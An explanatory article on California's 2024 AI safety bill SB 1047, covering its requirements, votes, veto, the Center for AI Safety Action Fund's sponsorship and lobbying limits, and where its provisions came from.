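# The Center for AI Safety's Role in Writing and Sponsoring California's SB 1047

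## What SB 1047 was and how outside groups sponsor bills in California

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models test them for catastrophic dangers and guard against them. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it sorted models by size rather than by how people would use them.

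Three outside groups sponsored the bill. Sponsorship by outside groups is a recognised part of California lawmaking and has no real counterpart in Congress. One sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, helped write the text. It is the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit better known for papers and tests of AI models.

### What the bill would have required

The bill imposed duties on developers of "covered models". For the first years, a covered model was one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. The bill also applied to companies that trained such a model substantially further; CalMatters (2024) put the spending threshold for them at $10 million.

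What these developers had to guard against was "critical harm". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it
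- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The official digest of the final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, lists the developer's duties. Before training began, the developer had to be able to shut the model down completely and implement a written safety and security protocol. It could not then release the model, or use it for much beyond testing, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to send the state Attorney General a statement of compliance and report safety incidents.

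The bill let the Attorney General sue violators and barred retaliation against employees who reported problems. Companies renting out large computing clusters had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would approve updates to the definition of a covered model. The bill also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, though only if a later budget paid for it.

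The threshold of 10^26 needs some unpacking. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. (The bill counted integer operations too, so a developer gained nothing by switching to a different kind of arithmetic.) Training a language model consists of an enormous number of these steps, and engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

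operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26, which would have met the first condition.

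FLOP in this sense is a total number of operations. People often confuse it with operations per second, which measures how fast a machine runs. The June version of the bill used both measures, defining a computing cluster partly by a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations, but real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of full speed.

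No existing system was that large when Wiener introduced the bill, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. By June, the text paired the operations count with the $100 million condition. A state regulator could revise the count from 2027 on, but committee staff stressed that only the legislature could change the dollar figure. The dollar figure mattered more over time because if computing prices halved, a developer could perform twice as many operations before reaching it.

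### From introduction to veto

The dates and votes below come from the legislature's own history of the bill, as copied in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

| Date (2024) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
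| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill goes to the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | |

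Some sources give other counts for the last two votes. On the day of the Assembly vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office reported 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, while CalMatters reported 48–15. Axios' *California AI bill heads to governor's desk* (2024) reported 29–9 for the Senate's final vote.

The Assembly discrepancy probably arose because, by custom, members may change their votes after the roll call if nobody objects, and the official total includes the changes. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for 28 August records several such changes, including two on a housing bill, where one member went from "Aye" to "No" and another from "Aye" to "Not Voting". One member moving from aye to no on SB 1047 would turn 49–15 into 48–16, though this explanation is only an inference from the arithmetic. The missing vote in the Senate count could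 have a similar cause or could be a reporter's mistake. In both houses, either count was enough to pass the bill, since an ordinary bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate.

### Author and sponsor

In Congress, the sponsor of a bill is the member who introduces it, and cosponsors are members who sign on. In California, the legislator who introduces and carries a bill is its author, and legislators who add their names are coauthors. A sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes the bill or helps write it, and then works to get it passed. Wiener's office followed this usage in its August announcement, which named Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors and three advocacy groups as sponsors. National bill-tracking sites often don't follow it. FastDemocracy's page on SB 1047, for instance, lists Stern under "Sponsors". Statements that Wiener "sponsored" SB 1047 use the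 word in its federal sense.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the research nonprofit behind the first of the three sponsors, is based in San Francisco and directed by Dan Hendrycks. Its researchers have worked on reading and steering the internal states of language models, and on tests of what those models can do. One of the tests, published a month after Wiener introduced SB 1047, estimates how much a model knows that would help someone mount a biological, chemical or cyber attack. It uses several thousand multiple-choice questions, and its topics overlap with the bill's list of critical harms.

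Outside the field, though, CAIS was known mostly for a one-sentence statement it published in May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in machine learning, also signed, and both later endorsed SB 1047. The statement was short enough that people who agreed on little else could sign it. It proposed no policy, whereas a bill has to specify who must do what, by when, and the consequences of not complying.

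CAIS is a charity, and federal tax law limits how much a charity may lobby, so the sponsor of record was a separate organization, the CAIS Action Fund. The second sponsor, Encode Justice, is a youth-led advocacy group founded by Sneha Revanur. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic power and public investment. Its director, Teri Olle, praised CalCompute in particular when the bill came out.

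### How a sponsored bill moves, and what the sponsor can do

An organisation that sponsors a bill can write the complete draft, but it needs a legislator, called the author, to introduce it. Legislators are selective, partly because both houses cap the number of bills a member may introduce in a session. The author also bears the political consequences of carrying the bill. The author can rewrite it, accept amendments the sponsor dislikes, or drop it, and the sponsor's main recourse is to withdraw its name.

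The sponsor then gives its draft to the author's staff, who send it to the Office of Legislative Counsel, the legislature's nonpartisan law office, because the office's attorneys take instructions from legislators. The attorneys put the language into statutory form, fit it into the existing codes and write the digest that opens the printed bill. All this is confidential. The resulting bill names only legislators, and its text doesn't show which clauses a sponsor wrote. The sponsors of SB 1047 also credited the bill to its legislator in public. In the February announcement, Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, called it "Senator Wiener's legislation" and said his group was proud to support it.

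Committee analyses regularly put a sponsor's name in the official record. Staff write one before each hearing to brief the members, and they normally identify the sponsor and the groups for and against the bill. Senate staff list the sponsor under the heading "Source". The Assembly privacy committee's analysis names all three sponsors of SB 1047 and lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress among the opponents. A sponsor can send letters and argue its case to the staff, but the judgement in the analysis is the committee's. Staff viewed SB 1047 favorably, writing that its requirements "are not onerous" and calling basic risk assessment the least Californians should expect of the industry. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, later voted for the bill. The analysis is reliable on what the June text contained but much less useful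 as a neutral assessment of the bill's merits.

At the hearing, the author presents the bill and witnesses speak for and against it. Sponsors commonly supply the main supporting witnesses, and a group with technical staff has an advantage when members ask how a model works. Most of the discussion also happens at hearings. According to the running times on CalMatters' page, the two Assembly policy committees spent 55 and 42 minutes on SB 1047, while the three floor votes took 21 minutes in total.

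Appropriations committees, by contrast, move costly bills to a "suspense file" and later announce in one sitting, without taking testimony, which bills will advance. A sponsor can therefore only lobby before the announcement. SB 1047 went onto the Senate's file on 6 May and the Assembly's on 7 August, and came off each with amendments.

Sponsors have the most room to shape a bill when it is being amended, though this is also where they have the least formal power. A sponsor can draft new wording, meet opponents, and tell the author which changes it could accept, but it cannot put an amendment into the bill. The legislature published ten amended versions of SB 1047, five in each house. Going by the bill's history, four came from the author acting through a committee, five followed a committee vote to pass the bill "as amended", and the last was made on the Assembly floor. When the privacy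 committee wanted further changes to the enforcement and whistleblower provisions, Wiener committed to work on them, because only he could make that commitment.

A bill's sponsor cannot speak on the floor, and even the bill's author needs a member of the other house to present it in that chamber. On the day the Assembly passed SB 1047, two members needed unanimous consent to bring guests into the chamber. Before a floor vote, sponsors count ayes, because a bill needs a majority of all members, not just of those voting. A member who doesn't vote therefore hurts the bill as much as one who votes no. Fifteen Assembly members did not vote on SB 1047, according to FastDemocracy.

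Because the Assembly had amended the bill, it had to return to the Senate for a concurrence vote, in which senators could accept or reject the changes but not revise them. The Senate had passed the bill 32–1 in May and approved the amended version 30–9.

The governor can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. Newsom received SB 1047 on 9 September and had until the end of the month to act. A sponsor, like any opponent, can write to the governor, brief his staff and recruit well-known supporters. It has no right to a meeting, and it cannot offer new text because the governor cannot amend a policy bill. After a veto, a bill can become law only if two-thirds of each house votes to override. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) lists the Senate threshold as 27 votes; the Assembly threshold is 54. SB 1047 had passed with 30 votes in the Senate and 48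 in the Assembly, so its supporters would have needed six more Assembly votes to override the veto, but neither house held an override vote.

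## How the Center for AI Safety came to sponsor the bill

Scott Wiener became interested in AI risk through conversations in San Francisco in 2023. That September he announced an outline of a bill, and he recruited outside groups to help turn it into full legislation. The participants agree on these events, but it is less clear when he first approached the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and how much of the eventual text its staff wrote.

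### The San Francisco gatherings and SB 294

In 2023 Wiener went to a series of "AI salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the future of AI. Cade Metz and Cecilia Kang described the salons in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund gave a similar account on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024, saying that people talked about AI risk a lot at San Francisco get-togethers and that Wiener took to the subject.

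The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that someone asked a former girlfriend of his to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch in the car on the way to the senator's office, and a few months later she heard that he had taken it to heart. The account is secondhand, and Alexander presents it as one small part of the bill's history.

In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, traces the senator's position further back, to his long acquaintance with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. He describes housing policy as the link. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the movement, had given $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. Open Philanthropy also gave CAIS about $10 million. Ball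 shows that the two causes shared a funder, but he offers no evidence that anyone in the housing movement ever discussed AI with Wiener.

Senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety proposal was SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, which he announced on 13 September 2023. It was an intent bill, which states what the legislature wants to do but contains no operative rules. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, published by his office, explains that such a bill could not advance that late in the year. Legislators publish intent bills to attract comments and replace the text later.

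The outline already resembled SB 1047. Developers of the largest models would have to present plans for safety testing and say how they would respond to warning signs. A reviewing body would assess the plans and conduct audits, and developers who failed to take appropriate precautions would be liable for the resulting harm. Cloud computing companies would have to verify the identity of their largest customers. The outline also included CalCompute.

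But SB 294 was less than three pages long, as TIME reported, and it set no computing threshold. Wiener had not decided whether liability should fall on companies or on individual employees, and he told the magazine that no existing agency could start enforcing such a law the next day. He planned to have the full text ready by January.

Wiener's office named one organization it had consulted on SB 294, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to detect dangerous behavior in AI models. Its founder, Paul Christiano, praised the proposal in the press release. CAIS does not appear in the release, though the office said it had also consulted "a broad array of experts," whom it didn't name.

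### Why they chose a state law

Wiener told TIME that ideally the federal government would regulate AI, but that California had a history of acting when Washington moved too slowly or not at all. He also expected California's rules to matter worldwide because so much AI development happens there. The proposal had a realistic chance of passing the state legislature, where Democrats held a supermajority in both houses.

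By the time Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, there was another reason for a state law. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but a later president could cancel it. Wiener's office described Congress as "paralyzed" and the order's future as "in doubt".

Four months later, Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) reported that CAIS and related groups worried that Donald Trump would undo Biden's work if he won a second term. Dan Hendrycks, speaking for CAIS, was more guarded in the remarks quoted. He called AI risk a bipartisan issue and, on the subject of political alliances, said that if Trump took a strong stance against AI safety, "it maybe makes sense not to ally with [him]". Wiener himself argued for a state law on the grounds that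 any president can change an executive order, whereas a statute would last.

Wiener cannot have begun the project to protect Biden's order from Trump, because he published SB 294 the month before Biden signed it. But fear that Trump would revoke the order helps explain why Wiener and the sponsors pressed on in 2024, when they might have left the matter to Washington. Trump did revoke it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

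Calvin gave a more general reason on 80,000 Hours. He said that California had already legislated on data privacy and green energy while Congress stalled, and that anyone who waited for Congress to act on AI might wait a very long time.

### Two accounts of how the Action Fund began

Calvin has explained the origin of the CAIS Action Fund at least twice, and the two explanations put the events in a different order.

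He gave the first version in May 2024 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast discussion of the bill with Ball and the entrepreneur Steve Newman. He said CAIS created the fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept contacting the center. He also said that Wiener published his intent bill, SB 294, and then asked the fund and the other two sponsors to help develop it into SB 1047.

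That summer, Calvin gave a shorter version to Pirate Wires, an online technology publication that was preparing a critical article about Hendrycks. He said CAIS set up the fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". In this version, the invitation came first and the fund seems to have been a response to it. Pirate Wires printed the remark in an editor's note and revised its article. In the revised article, Wiener contacts CAIS, CAIS sets up the fund, and only then does Wiener ask the fund to co-sponsor. This sequence differs from Calvin's remark and is closer to his account in May.

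In its tax return for 2023, which Intellispect has copied, the fund dated its formation to July 2023, so it was about two months old when Wiener announced SB 294. The fund also said in the return that it was still working to obtain tax-exempt status. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups, dates the tax authority's letter to September.

If Wiener invited sponsors only after that announcement, as Calvin said in May and again in August, the invitation cannot have prompted CAIS to create the fund. Calvin's second account can be true only if Wiener had raised co-sponsorship privately by early summer. He may have. In February 2024 he told Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, that his team had spent "nearly a year" meeting people about the bill, which would put the first meetings in the spring of 2023 (Albergotti 2024, *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein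 in AI*). But neither Wiener nor CAIS has given a date for their first contact.

CAIS may have built an organization to sponsor the bill because Wiener needed a sponsor, or it may have already decided to lobby when the opportunity to sponsor SB 1047 came along. The 2023 return fits the second account somewhat better, because the fund described its mission as promoting policy at both the federal and state levels. The fund also registered to lobby in Washington effective 11 September 2023, two days before Wiener announced SB 294.

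The fund began small, raising $718,870 and spending $139,139 in 2023, when it had two employees. The next year it raised almost $3.6 million and spent about $2.4 million, according to its 2024 return, a copy of which is on Siviq. Its spending that year included $501,237 in fees to outside lobbyists and $476,914 in legal fees. The fund named SB 1047 in its description of the year's work but did not divide the spending by bill.

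### What a charity may spend on lobbying

On the *Emergency Pod*, Calvin said that CAIS wanted a vehicle for direct policy work because 501(c)(3) organizations "aren't able to do" it. CAIS is a 501(c)(3), a charity exempt from federal income tax. His statement overstates the restriction, because these charities may lobby for or against legislation within limits, though they may not campaign for candidates.

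The default is the "substantial part" test, under which lobbying may not make up a substantial part of a charity's activities. The IRS sets no fixed percentage and considers all the circumstances, including money spent and the time of paid staff and volunteers. An organization about to sponsor a prominent bill therefore can't be sure how much lobbying it may do. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption and owe tax on all its income.

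Most charities can instead elect a numerical test under section 501(h), by filing a one-page form. Their lobbying limit then depends on their "exempt purpose expenditures", roughly what they spend on their charitable work. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* and Political Law Briefing (2026) give the brackets:

| Exempt purpose expenditures | Annual lobbying limit |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of the total |
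| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount over $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount over $1 million |
| Over $1.5 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount over $1.5 million, up to a limit of $1 million |

Take a charity with $10 million of exempt purpose expenditures. It falls in the last bracket:

$225,000 + 5% × ($10,000,000 − $1,500,000) = $225,000 + $425,000 = $650,000

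So it may spend up to $650,000 on lobbying, or 6.5% of its budget. The allowed percentage falls as a charity's budget grows, and charities that spend $17 million or more may spend at most $1 million on lobbying.

A charity may spend no more than a quarter of the limit, here $162,500, on grassroots lobbying, which is urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. Direct lobbying is communicating with legislators and their staff. SB 1047's supporters did both. Shortly after Wiener introduced the bill, Hendrycks posted a thread defending it and linked to a page that asked visitors to contact their state legislators. The Action Fund paid for the page. If a charity had paid for it, the cost would have counted toward the grassroots limit.

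A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25% tax on the excess. If the charity in the example spent $750,000 on lobbying, it would owe $25,000. A charity risks losing its exemption only if it normally spends too much, so one year of high spending is much less risky under the 501(h) test than under the default test.

Organizations exempt under section 501(c)(4), such as the Action Fund, may lobby without limit (Congressional Research Service, 2010), but their donors generally can't deduct their gifts from taxable income. A group that wants to do both research and lobbying therefore has good reason to keep a charity for research and set up a separate organization for lobbying.

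CAIS could legally have sponsored a bill on its own, and the fees the fund paid to outside lobbyists in 2024 would have fit within the $650,000 in the example. But employees' lobbying time also counts toward a charity's limit, and the fund had staff working on legislation all year. Without the separate fund, CAIS would have had to watch the total closely.

### Who wrote the text

Pirate Wires made the boldest claim about authorship, that the Action Fund wrote the bill "in all but name." The emailed version of the same article, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024), said only that the lobbying arm "helped draft" it. The article was mainly about a company that Hendrycks had co-founded, and its evidence on authorship was mostly Calvin's podcast remarks.

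Ball later repeated the phrase, naming both CAIS and Hendrycks as the drafters and calling Hendrycks the bill's "intellectual driving force". He referred readers to Pirate Wires for the details, so his article adds no independent evidence. Neither publication produced a draft, an email or a witness to the drafting.

Calvin described a more limited role. On the *Emergency Pod* he said that the sponsors had provided technical advice, while Wiener and his legislative director were closely involved and made the final decisions. The transcript is garbled here, but it includes a reference to amending language. When Pirate Wires quoted him, it left out that phrase, which was the part of his answer that best supported its case. In August he told 80,000 Hours that the sponsors had put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. He added that some legislators defer heavily to staff and outside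 groups, but that Wiener was "very deeply in the details".

Calvin had an obvious reason to emphasize the senator's control, since a bill looks better when an elected official is clearly in charge. But Wiener gave a similar account, telling the New York Times that he created the bill with input from CAIS's lobbying arm. Alexander, a supporter who relied partly on anonymous sources close to the campaign, wrote that the bill "owes much of its specifics" to its three sponsors. That is a larger role than "input" but still well short of sole authorship.

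Both claims could be right under California's sponsorship system. Pirate Wires was describing who wrote the text, and Calvin was mostly describing who had the power to accept or reject it.

According to the chronology Calvin usually gives, SB 294's outline already included the safety plans, liability, audits and CalCompute when the sponsors joined. The sponsors therefore cannot have originated the whole design, unless CAIS was also among the unnamed experts whom Wiener's office consulted. They more likely worked on what SB 294 had left blank, such as the computing threshold and the definitions, though this does not establish who wrote each clause. Others also influenced the text. Wiener told Albergotti that he had discussed the bill with OpenAI and Anthropic and had made "quite a few changes" before introducing it, some of them suggested by people who favored faster AI development.

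The public record gives a rough idea of who did what. Calvin worked full time for the fund in 2024 and spoke for it about the bill's text, including which amendments the sponsors would welcome. Thomas Woodside, a policy analyst at the fund with a computer science degree from Yale, had previously worked at a Georgetown University research center, where he wrote technical explainers for policymakers. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Episode 70* introduces him as having worked on the bill, and in it he talked about amending the bill in response to feedback. Neither man has said publicly which passages he drafted.

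Hendrycks was the fund's unpaid president, and the fund reported that he worked an average of five hours a week for it. He defended the bill online and in interviews, and testified for it before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July. None of this shows that he drafted any of the bill. The five-hour figure doesn't rule it out either, because it is a self-reported average and does not cover his work at CAIS. Ball's description of him as the driving force may be fair as a comment on his ideas, but it is not evidence of who wrote the text.

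Calvin singled out Wiener's legislative director, whom he did not name, as sharing the final decisions. Committee staff also treated Wiener's office as responsible for the text. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that earlier redrafting had mistakenly left the words "in 2024" in the definition of a covered model. Wiener agreed to remove them, and the staff did not say who had left them in.

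The sponsors and Wiener's office exchanged drafts in the months before February 2024, and the office sent a version to the legislature's lawyers. These documents could settle the question, but neither side has published them.

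## Where the bill's provisions came from

The drafts of SB 1047 are unpublished, so the main evidence for where each clause came from is its wording. Committee staff or a sponsor named the source of some clauses. Others only resemble an earlier document, which the drafters may or may not have used. In the first version, reproduced in the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), many definitions follow federal texts, and many duties follow promises that AI companies had already made. The bill's central rule, that a developer must try to rule out dangerous capabilities before training starts, has its closest match in a paper by CAIS staff.

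### Definitions from federal law

Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to give the Commerce Department their safety test results and to report how they protected the training of their most powerful models and who held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Until the department defined which models were covered, the requirement applied to those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

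The drafters of SB 1047 used the same threshold as Biden's order, in the same words. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis of the 20 March text, confirms that the two thresholds were the same. Other definitions in the bill match federal texts about as closely, but the analysis does not give their sources. The likely ones are Biden's order, Donald Trump's January 2021 order against foreign hackers, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and the Patriot Act of 2001.

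| Term | Wording in SB 1047 | Earlier federal wording | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | The same words in Biden's order | Documented by committee staff |
| Computing cluster | "theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second" | The same words in Biden's order | Inferred |
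| Customer records | "virtual currency wallet or wallet address identifier" | The same words in Trump's order, repeated in Biden's | Inferred |
| AI model | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" | The same words in the 2020 act | Inferred |
| Critical infrastructure | "debilitating effect on physical security, economic security, public health, or safety" | "debilitating impact on security, national economic security, national public health or safety" in the Patriot Act | Inferred |

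The definition of an AI model soon changed, and in this case the record shows who changed it. Judiciary staff worked with Wiener and others to combine wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, with wording from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as amended on 8 April, contains the combined definition.

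The bill's three main kinds of harm also come from Biden's order. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the bill was meant to pick up where the order left off and covered the same three categories of risk. The order covered models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable "powerful offensive cyber operations", or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight". The drafters kept these subjects but defined each by its consequences, in casualties or dollars. They replaced the evasion of human control with a model doing $500 million of damage through "conduct that would violate the Penal Code if undertaken by a human". Courts can apply this definition more easily because they can measure damage and consult the Penal Code, while evading control has no settled legal meaning.

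The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Since the comparison was with having no covered model at all, a developer could not defend its model by pointing out that a rival's was just as dangerous.

Critics disagreed about whether $500 million was a high threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and supported the bill, called the figure remarkably high and asked Wiener to remove it. Dean Ball argued on The Cognitive Revolution that it was lower than it sounded, because critical infrastructure includes hospitals, banks and telephone networks. He thought disabling a wastewater plant's computers for a couple of days might do that much damage. The institute also argued that a developer would struggle to apply the threshold in early testing. A test can show that a model finds weaknesses in software, but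 the cost of an attack depends on who uses that software.

Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. SB 1047 left this threshold out, so a specialized biology model could have been subject to the federal reporting rule but not to the California bill.

### Customer checks

Trump's 2021 order dealt with foreigners who rent American servers to carry out cyberattacks. It told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies record who their foreign customers were, how they paid and which internet addresses they used. Biden's order applied the same record-keeping requirements to foreign resellers of American cloud services. It also called for reports when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

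SB 1047 contains nearly the same list of records, without the restriction to foreigners. The bill required cloud companies to collect them from any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, check them every year and keep them for seven years. Wiener called these requirements "know your customer" policies, a term from banking, and said they would help keep AI systems from malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had recommended the same approach in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The bill shares ideas with their paper, but long strings of its wording are identical to text in the two orders.

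### Safety plans and the companies' own promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. They promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release" and "insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". SB 1047 also required testing before release and protections against "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, or inadvertent release or escape of the model weights".

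Judiciary Committee staff wrote that the voluntary commitments tracked the bill's obligations, and Calvin, speaking for a sponsor, described the bill as "taking those voluntary commitments and actually instantiating them into law". He also mentioned commitments that companies made in Seoul, but those date from May 2024 and cannot have influenced the original text.

Unlike the White House commitments, the bill required a company to write down in advance what would make it stop. The company's safety and security protocol had to identify the tests and results that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to describe "the conditions that would require the execution of a full shutdown".

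The bill's approach resembles the scaling policies that AI companies began to publish in late 2023, which say what dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what precautions it needs before it trains or releases a more capable model. Anthropic published one on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, under which it would deploy only models whose risk it rated "medium" or below after safeguards. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that the bill's duties were "modeled on responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers". His statement supports a general link to company practices, but he didn't name a particular policy.

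Senator Scott Wiener had heard of responsible scaling before either company published. His office said AI labs would have to practice "responsible scaling" when it announced SB 294 on 13 September, six days before Anthropic used the term for its policy. The phrase may have come from the Alignment Research Center, which the office had consulted. The center's evaluations team, now the independent nonprofit METR, was developing the idea at the time and published its own explanation later that month.

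### Ruling out danger before training

A developer that made a positive safety determination was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Before training a model, a developer had to work out whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, leaving a margin for safety and allowing for changes that other people might make to the model later. If it could, it certified the determination to the state under penalty of perjury.

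A developer that couldn't rule it out could still train the model, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Before training, it had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and put its safety and security protocol into effect. After training, it tested the model and could try again to make the determination. If it still couldn't, it had to add safeguards before release, and it couldn't release the model at all if an unreasonable risk remained.

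Nothing quite like this appears in Biden's order or the White House commitments. The nearest precedent is *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, all then at CAIS. The paper proposed that companies should have to give a "positive argument" for the safety of their training and deployment plans before training could begin. It also proposed that companies predict what a new system would be able to do. The paper appeared eight months before the bill, and Woodside went on to work on SB 1047 at the Action Fund. Nobody has said that the clause came from the paper, so the link is an inference, but it is the best evidence in the text that the sponsor contributed a central idea as well as technical detail.

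By the 20 March version, a developer that made a good-faith mistake about its model counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that the drafters replaced "positive safety determination" with "limited duty exemption" in April. The new name described the clause better, because a developer that made the finding was excused from other duties.

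The shutdown requirement is harder to trace. The bill required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping every copy of the model, including modified ones. Operators of large computing clusters needed a similar ability for emergencies. In May 2023 Microsoft had recommended "safety brakes" in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, but only for AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The resemblance is too loose to show that the bill's drafters used Microsoft's proposal.

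### The regulator, its auditors and NIST

The Frontier Model Division would have been a new office in the state's Department of Technology. It would have received developers' certifications and safety protocols, published anonymized incident reports, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, and issued "guidance, standards, and best practices".

Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues had set out a similar scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper whose many authors included staff at AI companies. They said that regulating the most capable models required a process for setting standards, a way for officials to see what developers were doing through registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards. They also mentioned 10^26 operations as a possible threshold, three months before Biden's order. They discussed enforcing the standards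 by giving powers to a supervisory authority or requiring licenses. SB 1047 assigned standard-setting, registration and reporting to the Division, and enforcement to the Attorney General. The link between the paper and the bill is inferred.

The bill's auditing provisions also had a precedent in Congress. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent oversight body that would license and audit developers of advanced models. SB 1047's version was weaker. The Division would accredit outside firms for three years at a time "to certify adherence by developers", but developers did not have to hire one. They only had to conduct audits, "including through third parties as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute objected that companies should not be "grading their own homework" and asked for audits by the Division or by certified outside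 auditors. Judiciary staff also suggested that Wiener consider mandatory audits.

Calvin and Ball disagreed on *The Cognitive Revolution* about how powerful the Division would be, and the bill's text does not fully support either of them. Calvin said the Division had no power to make rules and mostly received certifications. But the February and April versions required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included guidance from the Division. The Division could therefore have created binding duties by issuing guidance.

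Ball objected that fees and fines on AI companies would pay for the Division, as he said they do for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, leaving it dependent on the industry and insulated from the legislature's budget process. The same versions of the bill did include fees, but made the money available "only upon appropriation by the Legislature", so lawmakers could have cut the Division's budget. They would have had less reason to, though, with a fee paying for it.

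Covered guidance also included NIST guidance and industry best practices. Biden's order had told NIST to write guidelines for developing safe AI systems. That is probably why the agency appears first in the bill's list, though this too is an inference. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said developers couldn't know which practices or standards bodies would count. Wiener replied that the definition was open-ended on purpose, because the field was changing and nobody could yet specify all the right guidelines. Staff accepted his purpose but found the language "arguably overly vague".

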